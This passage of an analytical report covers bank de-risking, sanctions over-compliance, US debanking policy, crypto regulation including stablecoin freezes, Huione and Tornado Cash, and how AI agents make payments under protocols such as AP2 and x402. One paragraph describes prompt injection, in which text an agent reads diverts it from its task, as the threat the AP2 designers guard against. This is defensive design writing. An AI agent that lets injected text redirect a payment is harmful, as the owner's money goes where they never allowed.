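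Much of the $24 billion probably reflects ordinary caution rather than over-compliance. A Korean manufacturer has little reason to train a Russian distributor or design a pump for Russian buyers if the sale may soon be illegal, even if no bank or regulator would punish the manufacturer for selling now. Over-compliance would mean refusing a sale today just to avoid checking whether it is legal.

The timing favours caution as the explanation. Trade fell most where a ban was most likely, and the effect on never-banned goods was weaker in later waves of sanctions, when companies had more experience guessing what governments would do. But some of the same pattern would appear if bank clerks saw a pump on the American list and rejected a Korean payment without checking Korean law. Egorov and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unclear.

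The study's method also misses the crudest kind of over-compliance, refusing every payment from Russia. If Korean banks did this, sales of pumps and biscuits would fall together, and the comparison would remove that fall along with everything else that affected all Korean exports. The study is therefore strong evidence that a vague threat can suppress lawful trade, but it doesn't show how much of that trade banks refused. Measuring the banks' share would require records of which bank handled each payment after the invasion.

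The governments that imposed the sanctions wanted Russia to import less, so they may count this loss as a success, but the Korean company that lost a lawful sale would not.

### Closed accounts and the fair-banking order

In the United States, account closures became a political issue mainly because conservatives believed that banks were punishing them for their views. Operation Choke Point had done much to encourage this suspicion. In August 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14331, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". The order directs regulators to remedy past "politicized or unlawful debanking", prevent more of it, and identify institutions whose policies encouraged it, according to Cooley's *OCC Releases Initial Findings From Debanking Review*.

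After reviewing the nine largest national banks it supervises, the OCC reported in December 2025 that they had made "inappropriate distinctions" among customers because of their lawful business, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review* (2025). Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, called the findings a "nothing burger". In a blog post quoted by Banking Dive, he argued that the OCC had found extra scrutiny of some industries, not refusals, and that what the banks did was entirely legal.

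The OCC released its full report on 14 October 2026, after examining nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. All nine banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have restricted customers because of their beliefs or lawful business, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The affected industries included coal, oil and gas exploration, firearms, tobacco, detention centres and digital assets.

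This report partly answers Levitin because it includes actual refusals. In *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices*, Mullick (2026) mentions a bank-owned payment processor that closed the account of a merchant selling pro-Trump goods, and a bank that declined to serve an educational organisation because of its partisan ties. But the 100,000 figure is the number of complaints the OCC searched, not the number of people who lost accounts for political reasons. The banks have attributed their restrictions to regulatory pressure and concern about financial crime. The OCC announced no penalties.

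Federal prosecutors went further and sought records of account closures from banks (Ni, 2026, *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against debanking practices after the October report (Compliance Week, 2026, *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report*). Trump has also sued Capital One, and Law360's *Trump's Capital One Suit Tests Vast Debanking Powers* describes the case as a test of banks' broad power to close accounts.

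These measures would do little for a Somali transfer company. They mostly target refusals based on reputation, such as when a bank fears protests over a coal mine. The OCC has stopped considering reputation risk in its examinations, and its head, Jonathan Gould, wants banks to judge every customer by "objective, risk-based criteria". A bank that drops a transfer company for fear of being fined over terrorist finance can say that its decision meets those criteria.

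The administration is also giving banks new reasons to refuse people. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 consumers abruptly lost their accounts within a few months, and that experts believed the banks were reacting to the government's immigration policies. This is an inference about motive, but the later proposal on company owners' immigration status supports it. *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the proposal would explicitly let banks obtain extra information about owners if this might help to reduce risk. A bank that finds the answers troublesome can close the account.

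Customers often can't challenge a closure because they don't know the reason for it. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, and many have taken this to mean they should explain nothing. In September 2026 American regulators told them otherwise. As Morrison Foerster explains, a bank still can't reveal that a report exists, but it is allowed, though not required, to discuss the transactions behind it and tell a customer that a closure may relate to suspected fraud.

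In Britain, a bank closing an account under a contract agreed since 28 April 2026 must generally give the customer 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a specific reason. The government tightened the rules after the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's account in 2023 and internal documents turned out to discuss his views. There are exceptions for suspected crime, because a suspect could empty the account during the notice period. Banks can still drop customers they consider unprofitable, but those customers now have time to look elsewhere and a specific reason they can dispute.

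### FinCEN's proposal on effectiveness

American regulators also want banks to worry less about paperwork errors. On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge anti-money-laundering programmes more by whether they work and less by whether every form is in order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in FinCEN's announcement that Washington had measured success by "the volume of paperwork". The proposal covers banks, casinos, insurers, dealers in precious metals and several other kinds of business.

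The proposal separates the design of a programme from its operation. A bank would first have to set up a programme that suits its risks, putting more effort into riskier customers and less into safer ones. After that, regulators could take certain actions over how the programme runs only for the most serious failures, according to FinCEN's summary. They would have to consult FinCEN before acting, and examiners could not replace a bank's reasonable judgment with their own.

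The proposal could reduce refusals. In the earlier example, the bank refused a $2,000 account if the customer's chance of being a criminal was above one in 250. If the proposal cut the chance of a fine from 5 percent to 1 percent, the threshold would rise to one in 50. Many lawful customers and some criminals would then keep their accounts.

One objection is that effectiveness is hard to judge when banks rarely learn whether their reports helped to catch anyone. Congress recognised this problem when it passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The act's supporting statement, quoted by FinCEN (2026), called for more regular feedback between banks, regulators and police. Without that feedback, examiners may go back to counting reports and checking files. The consultancy K2 Integrity similarly argues that the outcome will depend heavily on how supervisors apply the rule. It adds that the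 new text keeps much of a withdrawn 2024 proposal that critics thought had failed to do what Congress wanted.

The higher bar for enforcement also has a drawback. Serious failures usually begin as minor ones, and an examiner who can't act on a missing monitoring scenario may have to wait until much of the bank's business is unmonitored. TD Bank's case is awkward for both sides because its failures would surely count as systemic under the new rule, but regulators had spent years raising smaller concerns without getting the bank to fix them.

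The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. The comment period ended on 9 June. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other bank regulators in April, issued a matching proposal in July. FinCEN had not set a date for a final version, according to BDO, an accounting and advisory firm. Firms would have about 12 months to comply once the rule was final.

### What each remedy gives up

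A safe harbour would protect a bank from fines if it had done certain checks, even if the customer later proved to be a criminal. It helps most when the checks cost less than the account earns. But criminals would learn which checks the bank must do and prepare papers that pass them, while the bank would have little reason to look further. Regulators could reduce that problem by withdrawing the protection from a bank that ignored an obvious warning sign, but a vague exception would bring back much of the bank's fear of being fined.

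Proportionate duties lower the cost of serving small customers by requiring fewer checks on them. The lighter checks also make small accounts more attractive to money launderers, who can open many of them under other people's names. Banks would need to watch for groups of accounts being used together, and pooled data would help.

A right to an account goes further by limiting the bank's power to refuse. The European Union already gives consumers who live there legally a right to a basic payment account, and the largest British banks must offer something similar. Banks can still turn away a customer if opening the account would break anti-money-laundering law.

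Limiting how much money can pass through a basic account can keep the harm to enforcement small. Suppose banks had to take back 10,000 refused customers, of whom one in 250 was a criminal. This would give accounts to 9,960 lawful people and 40 criminals. If each account could handle no more than $3,000 a month, the criminals together could move at most $1.44 million a year. One customer at TD moved hundreds of times that amount in cash. For ordinary consumers, a capped account seems worthwhile if the law also protects banks from fines for customers they were forced to accept.

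However, the cap would make the account useless to importers and transfer companies, which need to send large sums abroad. Giving an unlimited account to everyone who asked would defeat much of the rules' purpose. A safe harbour suits these businesses better, perhaps with a public body checking each transfer company once so that banks don't each have to repeat the work.

Foreign banks that lose their correspondents are harder to help. Turkey can't give its banks a right to an account in New York, and FinCEN's proposal would not change sanctions law, which can penalize American banks for honest mistakes. IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024) suggests that government-backed trade finance can help exporters in the meantime. A safe harbour for correspondents that had checked a foreign bank's controls would address the cause more directly,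 but it would also reduce the fear of penalties that makes American sanctions work.

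## Cryptocurrency and payments without an intermediary

Every payment described so far needed the consent of at least one bank, card network or payment firm. A cryptocurrency payment may need nobody's.

Suppose Ana pays her tile factory with a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. She keeps 48,000 tokens in an unhosted wallet, which means that she, rather than a firm, holds its secret key. She uses the key to sign an instruction sending the tokens to the factory's address, a string of letters and digits. A network of computers checks that the signature is valid and that her address holds enough tokens, then adds the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public record. The factory receives the tokens within minutes, without anyone asking for an invoice or checking names against a sanctions list. The network's checks also don't show whether the holder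 of the key is a person or an AI agent.

FATF's rules place duties on intermediaries, not individuals, so they don't explicitly cover payments made without an intermediary, with a few exceptions for sanctions. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that the rules don't cover makers of unhosted wallets either, unless the makers also provide a service such as exchanging tokens.

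Firms are usually involved at other points. Ana probably bought her tokens from an exchange, and the factory will need one to convert them into lira for its workers. The company that issued the tokens may be able to freeze them. If either party swaps them for another kind of token, it may use trading software that somebody operates.

The exchanges would matter less if the factory could pay its own suppliers in tokens. According to FATF, North Korean organisations already do something like this, using the stablecoin Tether to trade in military equipment and in copper for making munitions. FATF once tried to measure how common direct payments are, but data from different companies disagreed too much to give a definitive figure.

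### Exchanges and the Travel Rule

An exchange that trades crypto for ordinary money is the closest thing in this system to a bank. It knows who Ana is, which bank account she pays from and where she sends her tokens. It can check the blockchain for transfers between an address and known thieves. It can turn Ana away, report her, or freeze the tokens it holds for her when it gets a lawful order.

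An exchange loses control of a customer's tokens when she moves them to an unhosted wallet. If the tokens pass through several such wallets before reaching another exchange, neither exchange may know who held them in between.

The Travel Rule, which FATF extended to crypto firms in 2019, requires firms to send information on the payer and payee with a transfer. If Ana's exchange sends tokens to the factory's account at a Turkish exchange, it must also send that exchange the required details. If the factory uses an unhosted wallet, FATF still expects Ana's exchange to collect those details, but no firm at the other end can confirm them.

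Most countries that regulate crypto firms now have Travel Rule laws. In a survey that FATF (2026) published in July, 91 of 109 responding jurisdictions had passed them, up from 85 of 117 a year earlier. But 55 of those 91 had not issued a finding or directive, or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action. FATF suggests that many passed their laws only recently and are still setting up supervision. The answers are self-reported, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network didn't reply.

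Patchy enforcement especially weakens this rule, because it needs a competent firm at both ends of a transfer. Only 36 of the 109 jurisdictions have both a law and some record of acting on it. If transfers ran at random among the 109, only about 11 percent would have both ends in those 36 jurisdictions. The true figure is probably higher, because real transfers are concentrated in large markets, most of which have the law.

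Exchanges can also serve customers in other countries, and some seek customers where they have no licence. Of the 114 jurisdictions with licensing requirements, 39 now apply them to certain foreign firms.

Other governments ban crypto firms instead. In 2023, 11 percent of those surveyed had a full or partial ban, and by 2026 the share had risen to 23 percent. In FATF's July report, 16 of the 21 jurisdictions with a full ban reported taking action against firms that operate illegally, compared with 9 of 17 the year before. These figures don't support the statement in the report's summary that countries with bans have made no progress in sanctioning such firms. FATF's announcement of the report (2026) was milder, saying that these countries "continue to face challenges". The figures don't prove that the bans work either, because a country that shut one illegal exchange counts the same as one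 that shut fifty. A ban also leaves no licensed exchange to identify customers and report suspicious ones.

### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

The issuer of a dollar stablecoin typically sells its tokens to exchanges and large institutions and checks their identities. Everyone else, including Ana, gets the tokens from someone other than the issuer. The issuer can see every transfer of its token on the blockchain, but it sees the parties only as addresses.

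The issuer can still stop the tokens from moving. The token is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and the issuer can include functions that block an address or destroy the tokens in it. If the issuer blocks the factory's address, the factory can no longer use its key to move those tokens.

The power to freeze a token is in one way greater than any bank's. If the New York bank refuses the factory's payments, the factory can look for another route, but a frozen token is frozen at every exchange and in every wallet. A freeze works like a shared blacklist that every seller has to obey, and it reaches people who have never dealt with a regulated firm.

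Issuers are also well placed to use their power to freeze tokens. FATF reports that stablecoins were worth $316 billion in October 2025, with 95 percent of this in tokens backed by ordinary currency, which generally have a central issuer. It also cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, that stablecoins made up 84 percent of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025. Most illicit crypto payments, by value, therefore seem to be made in the kind of token that an issuer can usually freeze, a risk that the criminals evidently accept.

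A stablecoin issuer's power to freeze tokens has limits. Some stablecoins have no freeze function. An issuer rarely knows that an address belongs to a criminal until the police or a tracing company tells it, and by then the holder may have moved the tokens or swapped them for something else. Other parties can create versions of a token on other blockchains, where the original issuer's controls may not work. When two customers of the same exchange pay each other, the transfer usually appears only in the exchange's own books.

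A mistaken freeze could be very hard to undo. Ana has no account with the issuer and perhaps no contract. If the issuer blocks her address, she can't move those tokens elsewhere the way she could move her money to another bank.

In the United States, the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, requires issuers of payment stablecoins to be technically able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions, and to obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy tokens. An order must specify the tokens or accounts and be open to review or appeal, which should help someone in Ana's position. Crypto firms may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin to Americans unless the issuer can obey these orders and does. The Act also brings issuers under the Bank Secrecy Act, which gives them much the same duties as banks, including sanctions checks.

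The Act gave regulators until July 2026 to write the detailed rules, and it takes effect by 18 January 2027. Its effect will depend largely on how closely issuers must monitor their tokens after selling them, since FATF finds that most illicit activity happens at that stage. The Act's restrictions on who may issue and offer stablecoins don't apply to direct transfers between two individuals, so Ana could still pay a sole trader without going through a regulated firm.

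### Huione

Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, shows how a criminal business responds when an issuer freezes its money. It ran a payment firm, a crypto exchange and an online marketplace whose merchants sold services and equipment to scammers. Cambodia's central bank had barred payment firms from dealing in crypto since 2018, but Huione dealt in it anyway. FinCEN (2025) found that the group had received at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from thefts by North Korean hackers.

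In July 2024 a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in one of Huione's wallets because of alleged links to fraud and transnational crime. That September the group launched its own dollar token, USDH, and advertised it as "unfreezable". FATF sees a direct causal link between the two events. The timing fits, although Huione may have had other reasons to issue a token.

Huione launched USDH as an alternative to tokens that issuers can freeze, such as Tether, but it didn't stop using Tether. FinCEN cites an analysis by the tracing firm Global Ledger, which found more than $10 billion in Tether transactions involving Huione's wallets between 1 May and 17 June 2025. That total may count the same money several times as it moved, but Huione was still using Tether heavily eight months after launching USDH.

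This may be because freezes take so little of the money. The $29 million was about 0.7 percent of the $4 billion. If freezes cost a group 1 percent of the money it moves, a token that nobody can freeze is worth only about 1 percent more to it. The group will stay with the ordinary token if the new one is even slightly harder to spend or sell, as a token from a notorious Cambodian company is likely to be.

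More frequent freezes would give users more reason to switch to stablecoins without a freeze function. FATF warns that sanctioned Iranians may do so after the mid-2025 freezes of Tether linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. However, stablecoins backed by other crypto assets, which often have no central issuer, account for only about 3 percent of stablecoin activity, so moving billions through them would probably be slower and more expensive.

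American officials also restricted Huione's access to banks. In May 2025 FinCEN proposed barring US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the group, and it made the ban final in October. By then Huione's marketplace had already rebranded once. The marketplace sent customers to another one in which it had invested after the messaging service Telegram banned it.

The payment firm, Huione Pay, lost its Cambodian licence in March 2025. A company called H-Pay appeared on the central bank's list of licensed firms that June, and by November its signs were up at Huione Pay's headquarters. In December, after a run on H-Pay, a notice on the headquarters door offered customers a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". The central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026.

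FinCEN (2026) proposed in June to extend the American ban to H-Pay and to any "successor entity" that takes over Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. FinCEN would then not have to write a new rule each time the name changed, but banks would still have to recognise the successor, which is the usual weakness of a blacklist.

### Trading software and its operators

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, uses smart contracts to do the work of an exchange or a lender. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) puts the assets held in these services at $86.6 billion in May 2026, about 85 percent more than three years earlier. That is only around 4 to 6 percent of the crypto market.

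To swap one token for another, Ana opens a website, connects her wallet and approves the trade, and a smart contract carries it out. The website's operator sees her wallet address but needn't know her name, and can refuse addresses that tracing software links to crime. Other people may hold administrative keys that let them pause the contract or change how it works, and some have used these keys to contain a theft.

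The contract sits on a public blockchain, so anyone with the technical skill can send it instructions directly, and the website's operator can't stop them. Most users go through a website or an app because it is easier, so refusals there probably stop careless criminals more often than capable ones.

FATF's standards apply to any person who has "control or sufficient influence" over the service, however the service is marketed, but not to the software itself. To find such people, regulators can look at who holds the administrative keys, who receives the fees and who has the votes. Many services let holders of a particular token vote on changes, and in some cases fewer than 1 percent of wallets may hold a majority of the votes.

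In one American case, the founders of the trading service bZeroX transferred it to an organisation of token holders, Ooki DAO, and told users this would help it avoid enforcement. They kept enough tokens to retain control. In June 2023 a federal court ordered Ooki DAO to pay more than $643,000. Nobody had appeared to defend it, so the judgment carries limited weight as a precedent.

FATF's standards apply in theory to a service whose controller nobody can identify, but FATF accepts that regulators may have to treat it as unregulated. A truly decentralised service, which has no controller, falls outside the standards. For both kinds of service, FATF recommends working through the firms around them, mainly stablecoin issuers, exchanges, banks and website operators.

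Few governments regulate even the DeFi services with known controllers. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's questions on DeFi, four require such services to be licensed or registered, two have licensed or registered any, and one has taken enforcement action. FATF reports that 132 haven't identified any service in their territory that meets its definition. Regulation is difficult partly because many services have no legal form or obvious home country, and supervisors often lack the expertise to work out who controls them.

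FATF (2026) estimates that the 20 largest DeFi services account for more than 70 percent of DeFi activity, so regulators could cover most of the market by pursuing only those. In banking, that concentration would give a government a few firms to put pressure on. It helps much less if a DeFi service is software that nobody can change, because the government has no one to give orders to.

### Tornado Cash

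The US government tried sanctioning software of this kind. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that obscures the link between the person who pays crypto in and the person who takes it out. Its main smart contracts ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and its developers had given up the power to alter or stop them. On 8 August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its main sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use it, even for privacy. OFAC alleged that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including money stolen by North Korean hackers.

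The software kept running, but many people stopped using it. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transaction volume and user diversity fell immediately and stayed lower.

This is good evidence that sanctions can reduce the use of software that nobody can switch off, but weaker evidence that they reduced laundering. Lawful users had the most reason to leave, just as law-abiding companies were the first to leave when Congress banned gambling payments. Their departure may still have hindered criminals, since a mixer offers less privacy when fewer people use it.

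A group of Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, and on 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them, control them or exclude others from using them. It left any change in the law to Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

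The ruling covers software that no one controls, so it gives little protection to people who run a service. A year later, an American court sentenced the two founders of Samourai Wallet, another mixer. According to FATF, they had promoted it to criminals, and it had handled more than $237 million in illegal transactions.

### Do public ledgers help the police?

Defenders of cryptocurrency argue that it is a poor choice for criminals because the blockchain keeps a permanent public record of their payments. An investigator tracing an international bank transfer may need help from authorities in two countries, but she can follow tokens from one blockchain address to the next without asking anyone, even years later.

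Sceptics answer that the public ledger lists addresses rather than names, and that anyone can create a new address for free. The ledger also omits transfers inside an exchange. FATF concludes that public ledgers both help and hinder enforcement.

The theft from the crypto exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows that stolen cryptocurrency can be traced closely and still mostly not be recovered. Hackers working for North Korea stole nearly $1.46 billion. Bybit knew at once, and tracing firms around the world could watch the money move. FATF counts more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets through which it passed, a level of detail that no bank investigation could match. But by mid-2025 only 3.8 percent of the money, about $55 million, had been recovered, according to FATF's update that year.

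This is better than the seizure rates estimated for crime in general, but disappointing for a crime this visible. Knowing which address holds stolen money helps only if an issuer or exchange can freeze it before it moves again. A transfer takes minutes, while a formal request to a foreign government can take months. Faster contacts help. Hong Kong's police run a system for stopping crypto payments quickly, and FATF reports that rapid action there has sometimes contained stolen funds shortly after an attack.

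The ledger is also more useful for investigating some crimes than others. A theft gives investigators an address to start from, but a bribe or a drug payment looks like any other transfer. Software that searches for such payments therefore raises false alarms, as banks' software does. The companies that sell tracing software classify addresses in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. An exchange that relies on one company's software may refuse a customer whom another exchange would accept.

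Tracing may become harder. FATF notes that some DeFi activity is moving to specialised blockchains that the main tracing tools don't yet cover, and that services which pool many users' deposits make it hard to tell whose money is whose.

An address can usually be linked to a name only when its owner deals with a firm that has checked his identity. The ledger therefore can't replace the exchanges' records, and it is least useful where exchanges don't keep proper ones. It also exposes the payments of people who have done nothing wrong. A rival tile importer who learned Ana's address could see every payment she had made from it, including how much she paid the factory and when.

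## Identifying and limiting AI agents that make payments

A blockchain accepts a payment from anyone who holds the right key. If an AI agent is paying, though, banks, card networks and shops usually want to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to buy. Several companies are building ways to tell them. These schemes cover agents that somebody has authorised and is willing to identify.

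### How agents pay in late 2026

The simplest method is for the owner to connect an existing account, such as a shop account with a stored card, and let the agent order through it. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can work this way. Meta has a rival personal agent, Muse. According to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026), Meta is drafting an open standard with Stripe, Shopify, Walmart and others for how such agents deal with businesses.

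An agent can also pay with a card token, a stand-in for the real card details. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which gives its agents such tokens for American Express, Mastercard and Visa cards. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with, for example, a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects people to delegate more of this process over time. At launch the wallet was open only to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers.

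Other agents pay from a crypto wallet, mostly in stablecoins and mostly for digital services. Anyone who has the wallet's private key can spend the money, so *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) recommends wallets that enforce a spending cap, a list of approved payees and a time limit, and that let the owner withdraw the agent's permission. The stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the tokens, but it does not know the owner's limits.

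It is hard to say how much agents buy. OpenAI reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, but that figure covers all uses, and few of those people have ChatGPT Wallet. John Lewis, a British department store, has said that searches from AI agents rose from 0.3 percent to 2.5 percent in a year, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from RUSI, a London security think tank. This doesn't show how much the agents bought. OpenAI first tried selling through ChatGPT with Instant Checkout, which began in autumn 2025, but quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

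### One purchase under a signed mandate

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, to let an agent prove what its owner has allowed. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, is now developing it further. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of permission. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes data for a sample purchase of a $199 pair of shoes under a $200 limit. Suppose the buyer, Ana Corran, wants her agent to place the order while she is in a meeting.

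The agent first drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoes, the quantity and the shop. The payment mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop, for that order only. Ana reads the terms on a "trusted surface", a screen run by software with no language model, so the agent can't misstate what she is agreeing to. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. Both contain the agent's public key, so another program couldn't use copies of them. In the sample, they expire after an hour.

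While Ana is in her meeting, the agent puts the shoes in a basket, and the shop's system sends back a signed record of the order, including the price. The agent then completes the mandates by adding the exact order and signing with its own key. The mandates now include a hash, a short code computed from the order. If anyone changed the order, the code would no longer match, so nobody can attach Ana's permission to a different pair of shoes.

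Next, the agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, typically the digital wallet that holds Ana's card. The provider checks the signatures and the shop's name, confirms that $199 is within the limit, and releases a token for this purchase. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the order matches what Ana allowed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. Both return signed receipts.

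No firm needs to see the whole transaction. The shop learns which goods Ana approved, while the payment firms learn the amount and the shop's name but not the goods. The bank that issued her card can be told that an agent took part. If Ana later disputes the purchase, an investigator can use the hash to match the shop's record with the payment firms' record. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not set out how to resolve the dispute, so the mandates provide evidence but the card network or a court still has to decide who pays.

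If the price had risen to $205, the credential provider would have withheld the token and sent the agent a signed error. The agent would then have needed new permission from Ana. A forged mandate also ends the purchase. The shop must treat any condition in the mandate that its software doesn't recognise as unmet, but it can ask for Ana to approve the exact order herself. A shop that doesn't use mandates can send the agent to its normal checkout.

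The design is weaker at preventing repeated spending. The $200 limit applies to each payment. The specification requires the agent to wait for a rejection before using the same permission for another order, but payment firms may choose whether to block a second one. If Ana had approved five shops and nobody kept count, five orders of $199 would each pass the check, and she would owe $995. AP2 has a separate budget rule that caps the total, but it works only if a firm adds up what the agent has spent. The credential provider is the obvious firm to do this, since it issues all the tokens.

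AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions that divert it from its task. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker and leave the checks to ordinary software. In April 2026, the International Monetary Fund, quoted in *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026), raised the concern that an AI agent can give different answers to the same prompt, whereas payment systems depend on predictable rules. AP2 partly addresses this by letting the agent's choices vary only within fixed limits.

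### The card networks' schemes and x402

AP2 deals mainly with what an agent may do, and lets each seller decide whether to identify the agent. The card networks put more emphasis on recognising the agent. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes network schemes that give an agent a single-purpose token, on which the consumer can set spending limits. Some payment schemes admit only registered agents. Sellers' systems can also use Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol to recognise and authenticate an agent.

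The payment then goes over the ordinary card system, but the issuing bank usually doesn't have the owner's instruction. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is working on a way to provide it, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). If EMVCo succeeds, the card schemes and AP2 will overlap considerably.

The x402 protocol, developed at the crypto exchange Coinbase, instead lets an agent pay for individual web requests. It is named after 402, an old web code meaning "payment required". Suppose an agent needs one exchange rate from a data company. When it requests the rate, the company's server replies with a price and payment instructions. The agent signs a stablecoin payment, a service called a facilitator verifies and settles it, and the server sends the rate. The agent needs no account, contract or checkout page, which makes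 purchases of a few cents practical.

A valid x402 payment shows that a wallet had the money and that its key signed the payment. It doesn't by itself show who owns the agent or what the owner allowed, so any limits have to be in the wallet. If the data are worthless, there is no card issuer to reverse the charge. Public registries on the Ethereum blockchain are supposed to supply the missing identities and reputations, but Gong cites research finding that many of the registered agents were placeholders. Developers can also combine x402 with AP2, whose sample code includes a mandate that authorises an x402 payment.

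### Know your agent

Bankers and payment firms use "know your agent" to mean checks that tie an AI agent that makes payments to a responsible person and to the limits of its authority. The name is modeled on "know your customer". Gong breaks the idea into five checks, with monitoring for as long as the agent is in use.

Suppose Corran has an agent pay its tile factory. The bank would first establish the agent's identity, meaning who operates it and which legal person is responsible for it. To judge its capability, the bank would look at which model and tools it uses and how they have been tested. The bank would also check the agent's authority. The agent may be able to send money anywhere, but Corran has allowed it to pay only one Turkish supplier, up to $50,000 a month. For provenance, the bank would want records that link each payment to an invoice and an instruction. Finally, it would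 need to know who can pause the agent, withdraw its permission or dispute what it did, which Gong calls recourse.

Monitoring matters more for an agent than for most customers. Corran's business changes slowly, but its agent may behave differently tomorrow because the maker has updated the model. The agent's name, owner and spending limit would stay the same. Gong would let an agent make small payments to approved suppliers unsupervised, and would refer payments to new payees or for unusual amounts to a person.

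Digital signatures can give a bank fairly good evidence of an agent's identity and authority, but its capability is much harder to check. The bank would have to rely largely on the maker's reports of its own tests, much as it relies on Ana's word about who owns Corran.

Payment firms have a commercial reason to want these checks, because agents make old fraud signals less useful. Lev Brodsky, an executive at the payments company FinteqHub, gives the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with no sign of a human using the website. This used to look like an attack, but now it may be an agent buying something for a customer. In an invented example, a bank sees 10,000 such purchases a day, half of them fraudulent. If lawful agents add another 90,000, only 5 percent of the purchases are fraudulent, and a bank that kept blocking them all would turn away 95,000 lawful ones. A reliable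 way to recognise lawful agents would let the bank concentrate on the other purchases.

### The pilots of autumn 2026

Brodsky was speaking to Daly (2026), whose article *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* describes two pilots. In the first, which is live, Visa worked with BILL and Billtrust, two companies whose software handles business invoices. An agent starts paying an invoice that the buyer has approved, Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the agent, and BILL completes the payment.

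The second pilot involved the South Korean card company Hyundai Card and Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business. A Hyundai Card agent managed the euros in an account in Frankfurt and could ask to exchange currency when needed. An agent on the Kinexys side verified that agent's identity and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. It could then carry out the trade, refer it to a person or refuse. The companies have finished the first phase, with one agent on each side, and plan to test more.

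Both pilots involved known companies doing narrow tasks, and tested whether a firm could recognise an agent it expected and hold it to agreed limits. They are much less informative about a stranger's agent, or one that somebody is trying to manipulate. Daly considers the pilots far from the point where agents could choose suppliers and negotiate terms by themselves.

PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) describes a wider framework that is still in development. In September Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, announced that it would work with Visa and Mastercard on ways for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise one another's trusted agents. Gordon reports that the three companies will use an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank. In Europe, some of those working on standards want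 to use the EU's digital identity wallet as the basis for trust in agents, according to McConvey's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (2026).

### Who is legally responsible

An AI agent isn't a legal person in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom, so the bank's customer is still the person or company that owns the account. The bank must carry out customer due diligence on that owner and report any suspicions. Supplying the software doesn't by itself give the agent's developer a duty to report, though the developer could acquire one by holding or transmitting customers' money.

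An AI agent's maker may have a record of the conversation that led to a suspicious payment, but only the bank has to report it, and the bank may see nothing except the payment. At a House committee hearing on 2 September 2026, American lawmakers pressed the stablecoin company Circle on a related problem, the identity controls needed when software starts a payment, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

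British and EU law also requires payment firms to confirm that the customer is present. They must normally check two separate kinds of proof, such as a password and a fingerprint. An agent can't supply a fingerprint, and Freshfields notes that none of the current rules explicitly covers payments started by a non-human. One solution is for Ana to pass the check once and for the agent to carry a token proving that she did, with limits on how long it lasts and what it covers.

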